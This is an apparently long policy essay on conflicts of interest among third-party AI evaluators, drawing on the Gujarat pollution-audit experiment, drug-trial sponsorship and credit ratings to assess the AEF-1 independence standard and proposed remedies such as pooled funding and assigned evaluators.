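Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at some control plants, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers two measurements of the same pollutants at the same places for both groups. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution at 408 of the plants.

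### Too many readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the control plants' readings for dust (suspended particulate matter), which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit and that 73% were in a narrow band between 75% and 100% of it.

The back-checks showed that true emissions did not bunch in this way. Only 19% of plants were really in that band, and 59% were over the limit, compared with the 7% that auditors had reported. This counts against two innocent explanations for the bunching. Plants might have saved money by cleaning their smoke only as much as the law demanded, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet, but in either case the true emissions would have bunched as well.

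The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the audits did. A clean plant gains nothing from a report that it barely complies, so the auditors' false readings weren't all favours to the plants. The auditors probably often skipped the measurement and wrote down a number just under the pollution limit.

The pattern held across the other pollutants, though less dramatically:

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditors | Plants under the new system |
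|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same band, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The remaining excess of dust readings just below the limit shows that some false reports continued.

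Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants that hadn't hired them. This suggests that the firms had been slanting their reports in favor of the plants that hired them, and that the improvement wasn't just due to selecting more honest firms. When the researchers also adjusted for each plant's true pollution, the within-firm difference was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

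### Whether the plants polluted less

Average pollution at the plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network the four economists belong to, reports a 28% fall. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate of 0.21 depends heavily on a few very dirty control plants, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They argue against capping because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also high.

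The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants cleaned up and the rest seem to have changed little, probably because only the dirtiest were likely to be punished when auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

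### Why the effect of payment can't be isolated

The researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and the chance of being caught, all at once. The sample was too small to test these changes separately, so nobody can say how much of the 80% came from moving the payment to a central pool.

The accuracy bonus was the only change that came later than the others. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that it had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the back-checks helped, since audit firms in the control group became more accurate when they had recently had a reading checked.

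Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a central pool pays but plants still choose, plants can keep shopping for a lenient auditor. If someone else chooses but the fee is below cost, the auditor can't afford to do the work. Without back-checks, auditors might keep the higher pay without doing better work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who had been inventing numbers would therefore have lost money by becoming honest, unless inventing them had also become risky.

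Summaries of the experiment sometimes omit that the researchers raised the money for the study and that payment was only one of the things changed. For example, *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to design AI audits, cites the experiment as showing that audits were more accurate when they were paid for from a common pool of money distributed by the government.

According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across Gujarat since 2015, but the plants once again pay the auditors, at a fixed price. A plant that can't choose its auditor or negotiate the fee has little financial influence over the auditor, even though it pays. Choice therefore plausibly matters more than who pays, but J-PAL's accuracy figures come from the experiment, not the statewide system.

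The evidence on the statewide system is discouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the 2022 report on air pollution by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. It found that only six estimated the plant's total air emissions, and that five of those six got the calculation wrong. Some readings didn't match the regulator's inspections or the plants' automatic sensors, and the public couldn't see any of the reports. The mismatches don't prove that anyone cheated, and the 26 sites included power stations and refineries, which are very different from small textile plants. But random assignment does little good if nobody has time to read the reports. The regulator hadn't followed up on missing data, and the state had abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018.

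The central government has since adopted part of the idea. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors but leave the fees to later guidelines. The National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* says that the council was put in charge of the scheme in March 2026 and that application forms for auditors will be available soon.

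### Honest auditors in a bad market

Some auditors reported accurately even under the old system. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared 17 audit firms hired by plants in the control group. The worst understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations on average, while the best showed no detectable bias. The accurate firms' survival suggests that the market did not reward only leniency.

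More accurate auditors seem to have earned more. Hiring a firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy rather than the 25th was associated with a 12% higher audit fee, although with so few firms this could be chance. The same difference in accuracy was associated with about 22% fewer costly penalties for the plant. The researchers' explanation is that the regulator knew which auditors were good, so a fairly clean plant could hire one to show that its pollution was low.

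This is evidence that reputation can restrain bias, and it fits the behaviour of an AI developer that invites in a demanding evaluator. But the restraint can be weak. Good auditors found work with the cleaner plants, while most of the market kept buying false reports. Demand for good auditors also depended on a regulator that could tell them from bad ones and could punish plants.

The same auditors sold consulting to plants, as Accenture does to companies that use Claude. Plants that hired a consultant paid about 34,000 rupees on average, more than the price of an audit. More accurate auditors seem to have earned more from consulting as well, so a second line of business doesn't always push an auditor towards leniency. But that comparison included only 52 control plants, and the result wasn't statistically significant.

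### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Medicine has far more evidence on sponsorship than AI does, though almost none of it is experimental. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that more than 8,000 trials underlie the review.

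Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The review rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It had too little data to tell whether the two groups differed in their findings on harmful side effects.

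Sponsored studies did at least as well as others on the usual tests of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). A reader who checked only a trial's methods would have missed the bias.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested exactly the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Comparing the same drugs addresses the objection that companies may sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work. In an example that ScienceBlog reports, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are very few, but the full study covers many other drug pairs.

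Oostrom found that differences in how the trials were run explained little of this, but that publication bias was important, with unfavourable trials less likely to be published. The same problem arises when a developer's system card leaves out a test the company commissioned, and it can occur even when every researcher is honest. Registering trials publicly before they begin may reduce publication bias.

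The choice of what to measure can also help a sponsor. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (2017) linked the advantage of for-profit trials mainly to surrogate endpoints, such as a blood test result measured in place of heart attacks. AI benchmarks also usually measure a substitute for the outcome of interest.

Other studies of medical research disagree about how sponsorship relates to results. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry involvement and the size of the effect in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of the trials had no industry funding, which made a difference hard to detect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal experiments on statins, a class of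 heart drugs, and found larger estimated benefits in the studies without industry sponsorship. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others.

Lundh's review found that results and conclusions matched less often in sponsored studies. A separate Cochrane review of articles that summarise medical evidence found no sign that those with financial conflicts reported different results, but their conclusions were about twice as likely to favour the treatment. In medicine, then, sponsorship seems to affect the interpretation at least as much as the data. This is worrying for heavily redacted AI reports, because readers get mostly the interpretation.

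The analogy has a major weakness, however, because drug companies ran many of the sponsored trials themselves. Those trials are closer to the tests AI developers run on their own models than to an outside evaluation by METR or Accenture.

### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The large agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings, then began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the gap between Moody's switch in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) switch in 1974. These switches come closer than the Gujarat experiment to changing only who pays, although nobody assigned them at random.

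When Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) report in the published version of *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* that the increase occurred only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected the other bonds too.

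But the higher ratings may have been accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. This is consistent with the higher ratings reflecting better information. The later result seriously challenges the simple story about bias, because checking ratings against defaults is closer to a back-check. Jiang and colleagues only compared one agency's opinion with another's. The studies don't settle whether the payments made ratings worse overall.

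Issuers can also benefit by choosing among agencies. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to favour the issuer, and that issuers often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. The effect was strongest for complex bonds that are hard to rate. Investors partly saw through the inflated ratings and demanded higher interest on those bonds. They could do that because they had long records of each agency's ratings and of later defaults.

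Having someone else pay doesn't remove bias either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research suggesting that investors' preferences were likely to bias the ratings they paid for, although scrutiny from a company's other investors could counteract this. An AI evaluator with a new funder would likewise need protection from that funder's influence.

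### How much of this applies to AI

The Gujarat result is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can file false reports on a large scale, even when they could legally lose their licence for it. It's weaker evidence about how often AI evaluators do so, because the audits the plants bought were routine documents that few people read, while journalists, rival researchers and other companies study evaluations of leading AI models.

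The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI evaluations is in measurement. Back-checkers in Gujarat tested for the same pollutants at the same places with the same technology, typically ten days after the auditor, so a large gap between the two readings was hard to explain innocently. AI evaluators can repeat a benchmark on a released model, but a large gap can then have several innocent explanations, as it did with o3's FrontierMath scores. There is no agreed way to measure some other things, such as how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. If an evaluator deliberately reported 1.7 times instead of its real estimate of 2, no second team could show that the lower figure was false.

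A legal limit also made the bunching visible. A single plant that reports 148 against a limit of 150 may be telling the truth, so detecting a pattern takes several comparable readings, though not very many. If 19% of plants are truly in the band below the limit, the chance that at least seven of ten honest, independent readings would fall there is about 1 in 1,600. AI developers could supply ten readings between them, but they would first have to agree on a scale and a limit, and someone would still have to measure again to learn the true share.

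*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an auditor's pay not depend on the audit's results. The Gujarat accuracy bonus was consistent with that principle, because an auditor earned it by matching the back-check, whether the plant passed or failed. But an accuracy bonus also requires a second measurement to compare against, so whoever pays an AI evaluator can't reward accuracy on a question that nobody else can measure.

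Random assignment is possible without a second measurement, but it works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year. AI has a handful of specialised evaluators, and some jobs may suit only one of them, in which case random assignment changes nothing. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, which would suit a team working inside an AI company. They also expect reputation to restrain auditors more in markets with few of them, though they note that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without regulation.

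A public body could assign auditors to developers. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers this arrangement for private auditors and expects fewer conflicts of interest, but also delays and possibly worse access to evidence than the government itself would have. It adds that the conflict can return if the company is also the auditor's client for other services. Random assignment would therefore not solve Accenture's problem, because Accenture would still sell services built on Claude even if a lottery assigned it to evaluate Anthropic.

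Assigning evaluators also can't help if the developer never submits its model. In Gujarat, about 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, even though the regulator could legally close them for it. The researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants in the control group. AI developers face less pressure to take part, at least in Britain, where Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without giving the state's evaluator a chance to test it.

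## The evaluators' own independence standard and its gaps

AI evaluators have had to write most of their own rules, whereas a court and a state regulator made the rules for auditors in Gujarat. The evaluators' main attempt is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025.

Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Bak-Coleman counts twelve members, including METR, Guidelight and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. The standard's first author, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed too. So the people who wrote AEF-1 work for organisations that have to meet it. They know better than most outsiders how developers apply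 pressure, but they have a reason to avoid any rule that would disqualify their colleagues.

### What AEF-1 forbids and what it only requires evaluators to disclose

AEF-1 covers independence, access and transparency, and it comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Its rules on conflicts of interest vary a lot in strength:

| Situation | What AEF-1 requires |
|---|---|
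| The developer controls the evaluator's organisation or finances | Forbidden |
| Someone on the team directly owns shares in the developer | That person must step aside |
| A competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator | Disclosure |
| Someone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor | An answer on the checklist |
| Any other potential conflict relevant to the evaluation | Disclosure |

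*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) paraphrases the rule on shares. Evaluators must also publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

The ban on control does not cover dependence, so an evaluator can meet it while depending heavily on a developer that has no power over its decisions. Anthropic, a developer, rules out financial or operational dependence in its own criteria, which makes its test stricter on paper than the evaluators' own.

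AEF-1 also permits very different funding policies. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to be consistent with AEF-1, allows both these donations and paid evaluations, though Transluce says it has not carried out any paid evaluations. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations that METR's rule would have barred.

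Transluce deserves credit for publishing those percentages, which are more informative than METR's list of donors without amounts. But Transluce is now assessing OpenAI's tests, and it received about five times as much money from employees of OpenAI's main rival as from OpenAI's own employees. Disclosing this still leaves readers to judge how much it matters.

At least three published evaluations have used AEF-1: METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Transluce's evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, and METR's November assessment of Anthropic. SecureBio has adopted the standard in its published principles.

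### The open letter of September 2026

The Forum asked for more in its open letter of 18 September 2026, which responded to the developers' promises to embed evaluators. Transluce later put the number of signatories above 200. Those whom the AI Evaluator Forum lists include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with several people who run evaluation organisations. The signatories set five minimum conditions:

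- **Independence.** This condition covers ownership, other significant commercial business, payment that depends on findings, and editorial control.
- **Different viewpoints.** Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them tell the public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction should be time-limited and restricted to critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
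- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can be confident of keeping after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable work can see, and talk to relevant staff one-on-one.

The condition on commercial business goes well beyond AEF-1's ban on control, and it is the one Accenture fails. It also favours the small specialist groups whose leaders signed the letter over the large consultancies that might compete with them. The conflict at Accenture is real, so this doesn't make the rule a bad one, but the signatories have a stake in who gets the work.

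The limit on redaction may be weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could probably describe its redactions of METR's November assessment as protecting both intellectual property and public safety. A time limit on redactions might have made more difference, because outsiders could eventually have read the evidence.

A more important weakness is that the signatories' condition on retaliation mentions lawsuits and funding but not the renewal of access. Losing access is what METR and Transluce have most reason to worry about, since neither takes fees from the developers it is assessing. A developer could decline to invite an evaluator back and still say that it hasn't retaliated.

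### Recent work and future jobs

Bak-Coleman's second essay, of 3 December 2026, is the most detailed public criticism of AEF-1. It lists the standard's loopholes and compares several of them with rules from medicine and science. He complains that the document is about 19 pages long, yet nearly all of its 39 references are about AI and around a third are to the authors' own work. The conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, by comparison, is about a page long.

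His best example is the checklist question on employment. Evaluators must say whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". They can truthfully answer no even if a staff member left the developer last month or has just finished a consulting contract there.

Bak-Coleman gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion. OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model, and he later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they are from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and Transluce's report was out by September 2026, so work on that model would fall well within that period.

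Nothing in this example suggests that Hewitt went easy on OpenAI. Persuasion and mental health are different subjects, and someone who has studied a model before may well be better at finding its faults. *PNAS* and its readers would both want the consulting disclosed because they can't weigh a connection they don't know about.

The same gap applies to people who change employers. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI and three other companies. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's AEF-1 checklist omits Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI.

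The checklist question on simultaneous employment also doesn't cover prospective jobs. METR accurately answered "No" for its November assessment, although it disclosed that one person on the assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

The disclosure also weakens Bak-Coleman's case a little. AEF-1 has a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and job talks surely qualify. He claims only that no specific prompt would catch such conflicts. Still, a general duty works best for evaluators who are already inclined to be candid. A specific question is harder to avoid, because an evaluator would have to answer it falsely to hide a conflict, whereas under a general duty they can just decide the conflict isn't relevant.

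Better wording would fix most of these gaps. The Forum could replace "simultaneously" with a period of four years, include consulting, and add a question about job offers and negotiations. It should probably include unpaid advice too. METR wrote in its November 2025 report that it was continuing to help AI companies develop their safety policies. An evaluator who helped write a policy may later have to judge whether the company is following it. But no question can reveal that an evaluator is hoping for a job if they have told nobody.

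### Control by a competitor

AEF-1 forbids the "system provider", meaning the developer whose model is being evaluated, from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman notes that OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaking that rule. The evaluators would have to disclose any equity stake. Goodfire, for example, would have to disclose whatever stake Anthropic still holds in it.

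An evaluator from a rival company would have a more obvious incentive to be harsh than to be lenient. But two companies that evaluated each other could also both go easy, and a harsh report does little for safety if the public can dismiss it as a competitor's attack.

The omission looks like an oversight. The employment question covers direct competitors, so AEF-1 evidently treats rivals as a possible source of bias. The September letter also rules out ownership or governance by "frontier AI companies" in general, which would cover a competitor. The Forum could copy that phrase into AEF-1.

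A minority stake would still be allowed, and the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a useful rule for such cases. They consider a tie relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one their guidelines address. According to Bak-Coleman, a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could let a conflicted expert explain a technical method while giving that person no part in the conclusions.

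### Family, friends and colleagues

Bak-Coleman illustrates several gaps in the standard with a hypothetical family. A co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. Their father has invested in the company and funds the new organisation through his charity.

Descriptions of AEF-1 differ on whether it covers the sister's shares. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* says the rule on direct equity extends to immediate family, which would normally include a sister. Bak-Coleman says it extends only to a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependent. Transluce uses this shorter list in its own policy, so at least one leading member doesn't automatically exclude someone whose brother or sister owns valuable shares in a developer.

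The standard could easily add siblings and parents, but friends are harder to include because friendship has no legal definition and people disagree about when it begins. The Forum could at least require evaluators to disclose partners, relatives and housemates who work on the system under evaluation. These disclosures would supply the detail missing from METR's general statement about social ties.

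Even this would not solve the problem of ties between colleagues. The field has so few specialists that nearly everyone has worked with someone at a leading developer, and readers learn little from a form on which every evaluator ticks the same box.

### Donors with stakes in developers

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This can happen even at Transluce, which discloses a lot, because its policy counts a donor as a "developer employee" only if the person worked for a developer at the time of the gift. That excludes a founder who retired the month before and an early investor who never worked there, although either might have far more money at stake than a current engineer.

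The Forum could require evaluators to ask every large donor about holdings in AI developers and to publish the answers. Donors can be secretive about their investments, but an evaluator could report that a donor declined to answer. Some donors have moved their shares into charitable foundations. Bak-Coleman expects this reply to his criticism but doesn't think it settles the matter, because he is concerned with the overall structure and how it looks to the public. A foundation whose endowment is mostly one company's shares still has less to give away when the share price falls.

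Knowing which donors have financial stakes in AI would not increase the number of donors without them. If Transluce gave up the money it received from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, it would need other funders to replace 38% of its 2025 revenue, and some of the most likely replacements have also invested in AI.

### The case for a minimum standard

Charnock and colleagues, writing before either of Bak-Coleman's essays, give the fullest defence of having evaluators disclose and manage their ties to developers. They argue that excluding everyone with past ties would probably be impractical, and also undesirable because people who have worked for developers know how their systems work. They add that long cooling-off periods would make it harder to recruit.

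This is a strong argument against bans, because excluding anyone who had worked at a leading developer in the past four years might leave a group as small as METR without the people it needs most. But it's a poor defence of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found, since asking evaluators about past employment only adds a line to a form and excludes nobody. The *PNAS* rule he quotes is also about disclosure.

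A ban seems worth its drawbacks only for job negotiations, because it would apply to one person for a few weeks or months, and the evaluator could move that person to another project.

The Forum can also fairly point out that AEF-1's title presents it as a minimum. The September letter describes AEF-1 as an example and says far more work is needed. A minimum standard is reasonable for a first version, as long as readers don't treat a completed checklist as proof of independence. The word "Independent" in the title makes that mistake more likely.

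Bak-Coleman overstates his case when he says the guidelines "paint independence over" what he calls "clearly captured evaluations". He shows that evaluators had ties the checklist missed, but not that any of those ties changed a finding. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August report is some evidence against capture.

### What disclosure can't fix

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited back. This is the most serious gap, and better drafting won't close it. The Forum could ask whether the evaluator hopes for future access, but almost every evaluator would answer yes, so the answers wouldn't help readers decide which reports to trust less.

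Even a disclosure that distinguishes between evaluators leaves readers with a hard calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in five has a serious flaw and that a good evaluator finds the flaw 80% of the time, with no false alarms. If the evaluator reports every flaw it finds, a model with a clean report has about a 5% chance of being flawed. That chance rises to between 6% and 7% if the evaluator withholds one in ten of the flaws it finds, and to 13% if it withholds half.

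Readers can learn from a disclosed conflict of interest that an evaluator might be withholding flaws, but not how often this happens. A long record of past accuracy helped bond investors recognize inflated ratings, but nobody has such a record for AI evaluators. Disclosure also doesn't reveal the flaws an evaluator left out, so even a reader who correctly guesses how often evaluators omit them doesn't learn which model is dangerous.

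Medicine has had disclosure rules for years, and sponsored drug trials have still tended to favour the sponsor's product. But the rules were useful, since the Cochrane reviewers could measure this tendency only by finding out who had paid for each trial. A fuller AEF-1 checklist would let someone do the same for AI evaluations once there are enough of them to compare.

An evaluator's need for future access comes from its agreement with the developer, so reducing that need would mean changing the agreement. Adan and colleagues treat independence as a property of such arrangements, not of evaluators alone. They recommend that organisers of joint testing programmes set multi-year terms, write down how long access lasts and how participants can renew it, and share those terms with the participants. When they checked Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents against these recommendations,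 they found no public record of how long its access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

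## Proposed remedies compared

An evaluator has less reason to please a developer that can't dismiss it. Some proposals would remove all or part of developers' power to dismiss evaluators. Others would leave that power in place but make it easier to catch an evaluator that softens a finding. Nearly all the evidence for these proposals comes from other industries.

### Three designs from 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January, proposes a design that borrows heavily from financial audit. Private auditors would check a developer's safety claims against evidence the public can't see, and would examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. The paper defines four levels of audit, ranked by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level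 could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet has the methods to do that.

The paper also proposes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the Gujarat researchers remeasured pollution.

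The paper warns that even if an auditor's pay doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may still believe that future work or access does. It calls for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. It lists several possible payers, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy, but considers the evidence too limited to choose between them. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organisations would presumably gain work from such a system.

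Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work inside a developer continuously, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, with the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. A developer that refused a request for more access would have to give a specific reason. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and take serious unresolved problems to the board. The developer would then publish a plan saying which recommendations it intends to adopt. The arrangement depends on an agreement between the two sides, so a developer that disliked the reports could presumably let the agreement lapse.

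*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, from November, proposes a law that would make AI companies pay into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale. One public or non-profit body would license evaluators, which the paper calls independent verification organisations. A separately governed fund administrator, rather than the developer, would then choose an evaluator for each job and pay it.

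Evaluators would bid for a job by submitting a written plan, and a committee would compare their competence before their prices. The company could object to the winner only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. The administrator would pay at milestones, such as delivery of the evidence, and an evaluator would earn no more for a favourable report or for finding extra failures. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

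The paper also proposes barring evaluators from selling advice to companies they evaluate. That rule would not cover much of the conflict of interest at Accenture, which sells its Claude services to other businesses.

This design does the most to free evaluators from developers, but it could leave the public with less information. The company and the licensing body would get the full findings, while the public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits, along with pooled statistics without company names. METR's assessment of Anthropic contained more information than that, even after heavy redaction.

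The paper's precedents are also weaker than they look. It cites the PCAOB as a model for a pooled fund, but the fees that listed companies pay to the PCAOB fund its oversight of auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. It also cites the fees that drug companies pay to the US Food and Drug Administration, but those fund the agency's review of clinical trials, many of which the companies run themselves. The Gujarat experiment is a closer precedent because someone other than the audited company both assigned and paid the auditor.

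### What each remedy changes and what it leaves

| Remedy | Reduces | Leaves in place | Run by | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees and assigned evaluators | Developers' control of hiring and fees | Control of access, unless the law removes it | Fund administrator | New laws and new bodies | Gujarat experiment |
| Government evaluators with a right of access | Refusal and dismissal by developers | Political pressure | Regulator | Public staff and salaries | Long use in other industries |
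| Licensed evaluators | Use of unqualified evaluators | Developers' choice among them | Regulator | Inspections | Poor record without other reforms |
| Legal protection | Fear of lawsuits | Fear of losing access | Legislators, or the contract | Possible gaps in liability | Practice in cybersecurity |
| Rotation and cooling-off periods | Hope of renewal or a job | Choice of the next evaluator | Evaluators or a regulator | Lost experience, harder recruitment | Common in audit, weak alone in Gujarat |
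| Several evaluators at once | Reliance on one opinion | Pressure that all of them feel | Developer or regulator | More scarce staff | Mostly argument |
| Limits on redaction | Hidden evidence | Softening before publication | Arbitrator | Risk of leaks | A few early contracts |

Finding enough money for a pooled fund is easier than passing a law that makes companies pay into a fund they don't control. Anthropic's half of the planned investment with Accenture could pay for about 400 evaluators for five years, at $500,000 each a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, so one developer's planned spending could support a field about as large as the existing one.

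Government evaluators with a legal right of access would have the strongest position, since a developer could neither turn them away nor fire them. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded but has no such right. Charnock and colleagues point to federal inspectors who are continuously present in American slaughterhouses, nuclear plants and the largest banks. These examples show that governments can run such a system for decades and that companies can operate under it, but not how often inspectors are lenient with the companies they inspect.

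A licence lets a regulator exclude evaluators who are incompetent or dishonest, but a developer can still pick the most lenient of those that remain. Gujarat could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it made little difference. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shopped for lenient ratings among credit rating agencies that also had official status. Licensing works better if the regulator inspects the evaluators' work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests checking a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that have drawn credible complaints, and giving no new assignments to evaluators with serious failings.

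Legal protection addresses the separate threat of lawsuits. Most evaluators have far less money than the companies they assess, and a lawsuit over an unwelcome report could ruin a small evaluator even if it won. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may therefore decline to assess the riskiest systems, where outside assessment is most useful. It recommends safe harbours, which protect people from legal action if they test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Many software companies already make similar promises to computer security researchers. Charnock and colleagues propose writing the protection into the contract and withdrawing it from an evaluator who goes beyond the agreed tests.

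An overly generous safe harbour could leave nobody liable when an audit carelessly misses a danger. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, seems to run this risk because it would let people sue an evaluator only for wilful misconduct. Even a well-drafted safe harbour doesn't stop a developer from declining to invite an evaluator back.

Rotation could help because an evaluator whose term will end in two years, whatever it reports, can't earn a renewal by being lenient. Its staff might still hope for a job at the developer, which cooling-off periods are meant to address. Rotation is burdensome in a small field because new evaluators have to learn a company's systems from the beginning. As an easier substitute, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators' colleagues who don't work inside the developer regularly review the findings. *Frontier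 AI Auditing* suggests letting a developer's recent employees give narrow technical help but not lead an audit.

The evidence on rotation alone is discouraging. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant didn't stop false reports. This may be because a firm that had to leave one plant needed others to hire it, and a reputation for strictness wouldn't have helped it get hired.

How much it helps to use several evaluators depends on whether they miss or withhold the same flaws. Suppose each evaluator finds 80% of serious flaws but withholds half of what it finds, so that it reports 40%. Three such evaluators would together report 78% of the flaws if their failures were unrelated. But all three would know that the developer cares most about the most damaging findings, so they might withhold the same ones. If they all withheld the same half, they could report at most 50% of the flaws,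 and adding more evaluators who did the same would not raise that limit. Using several evaluators therefore protects better against one group's mistakes or personal ties than against a developer's influence over all of them.

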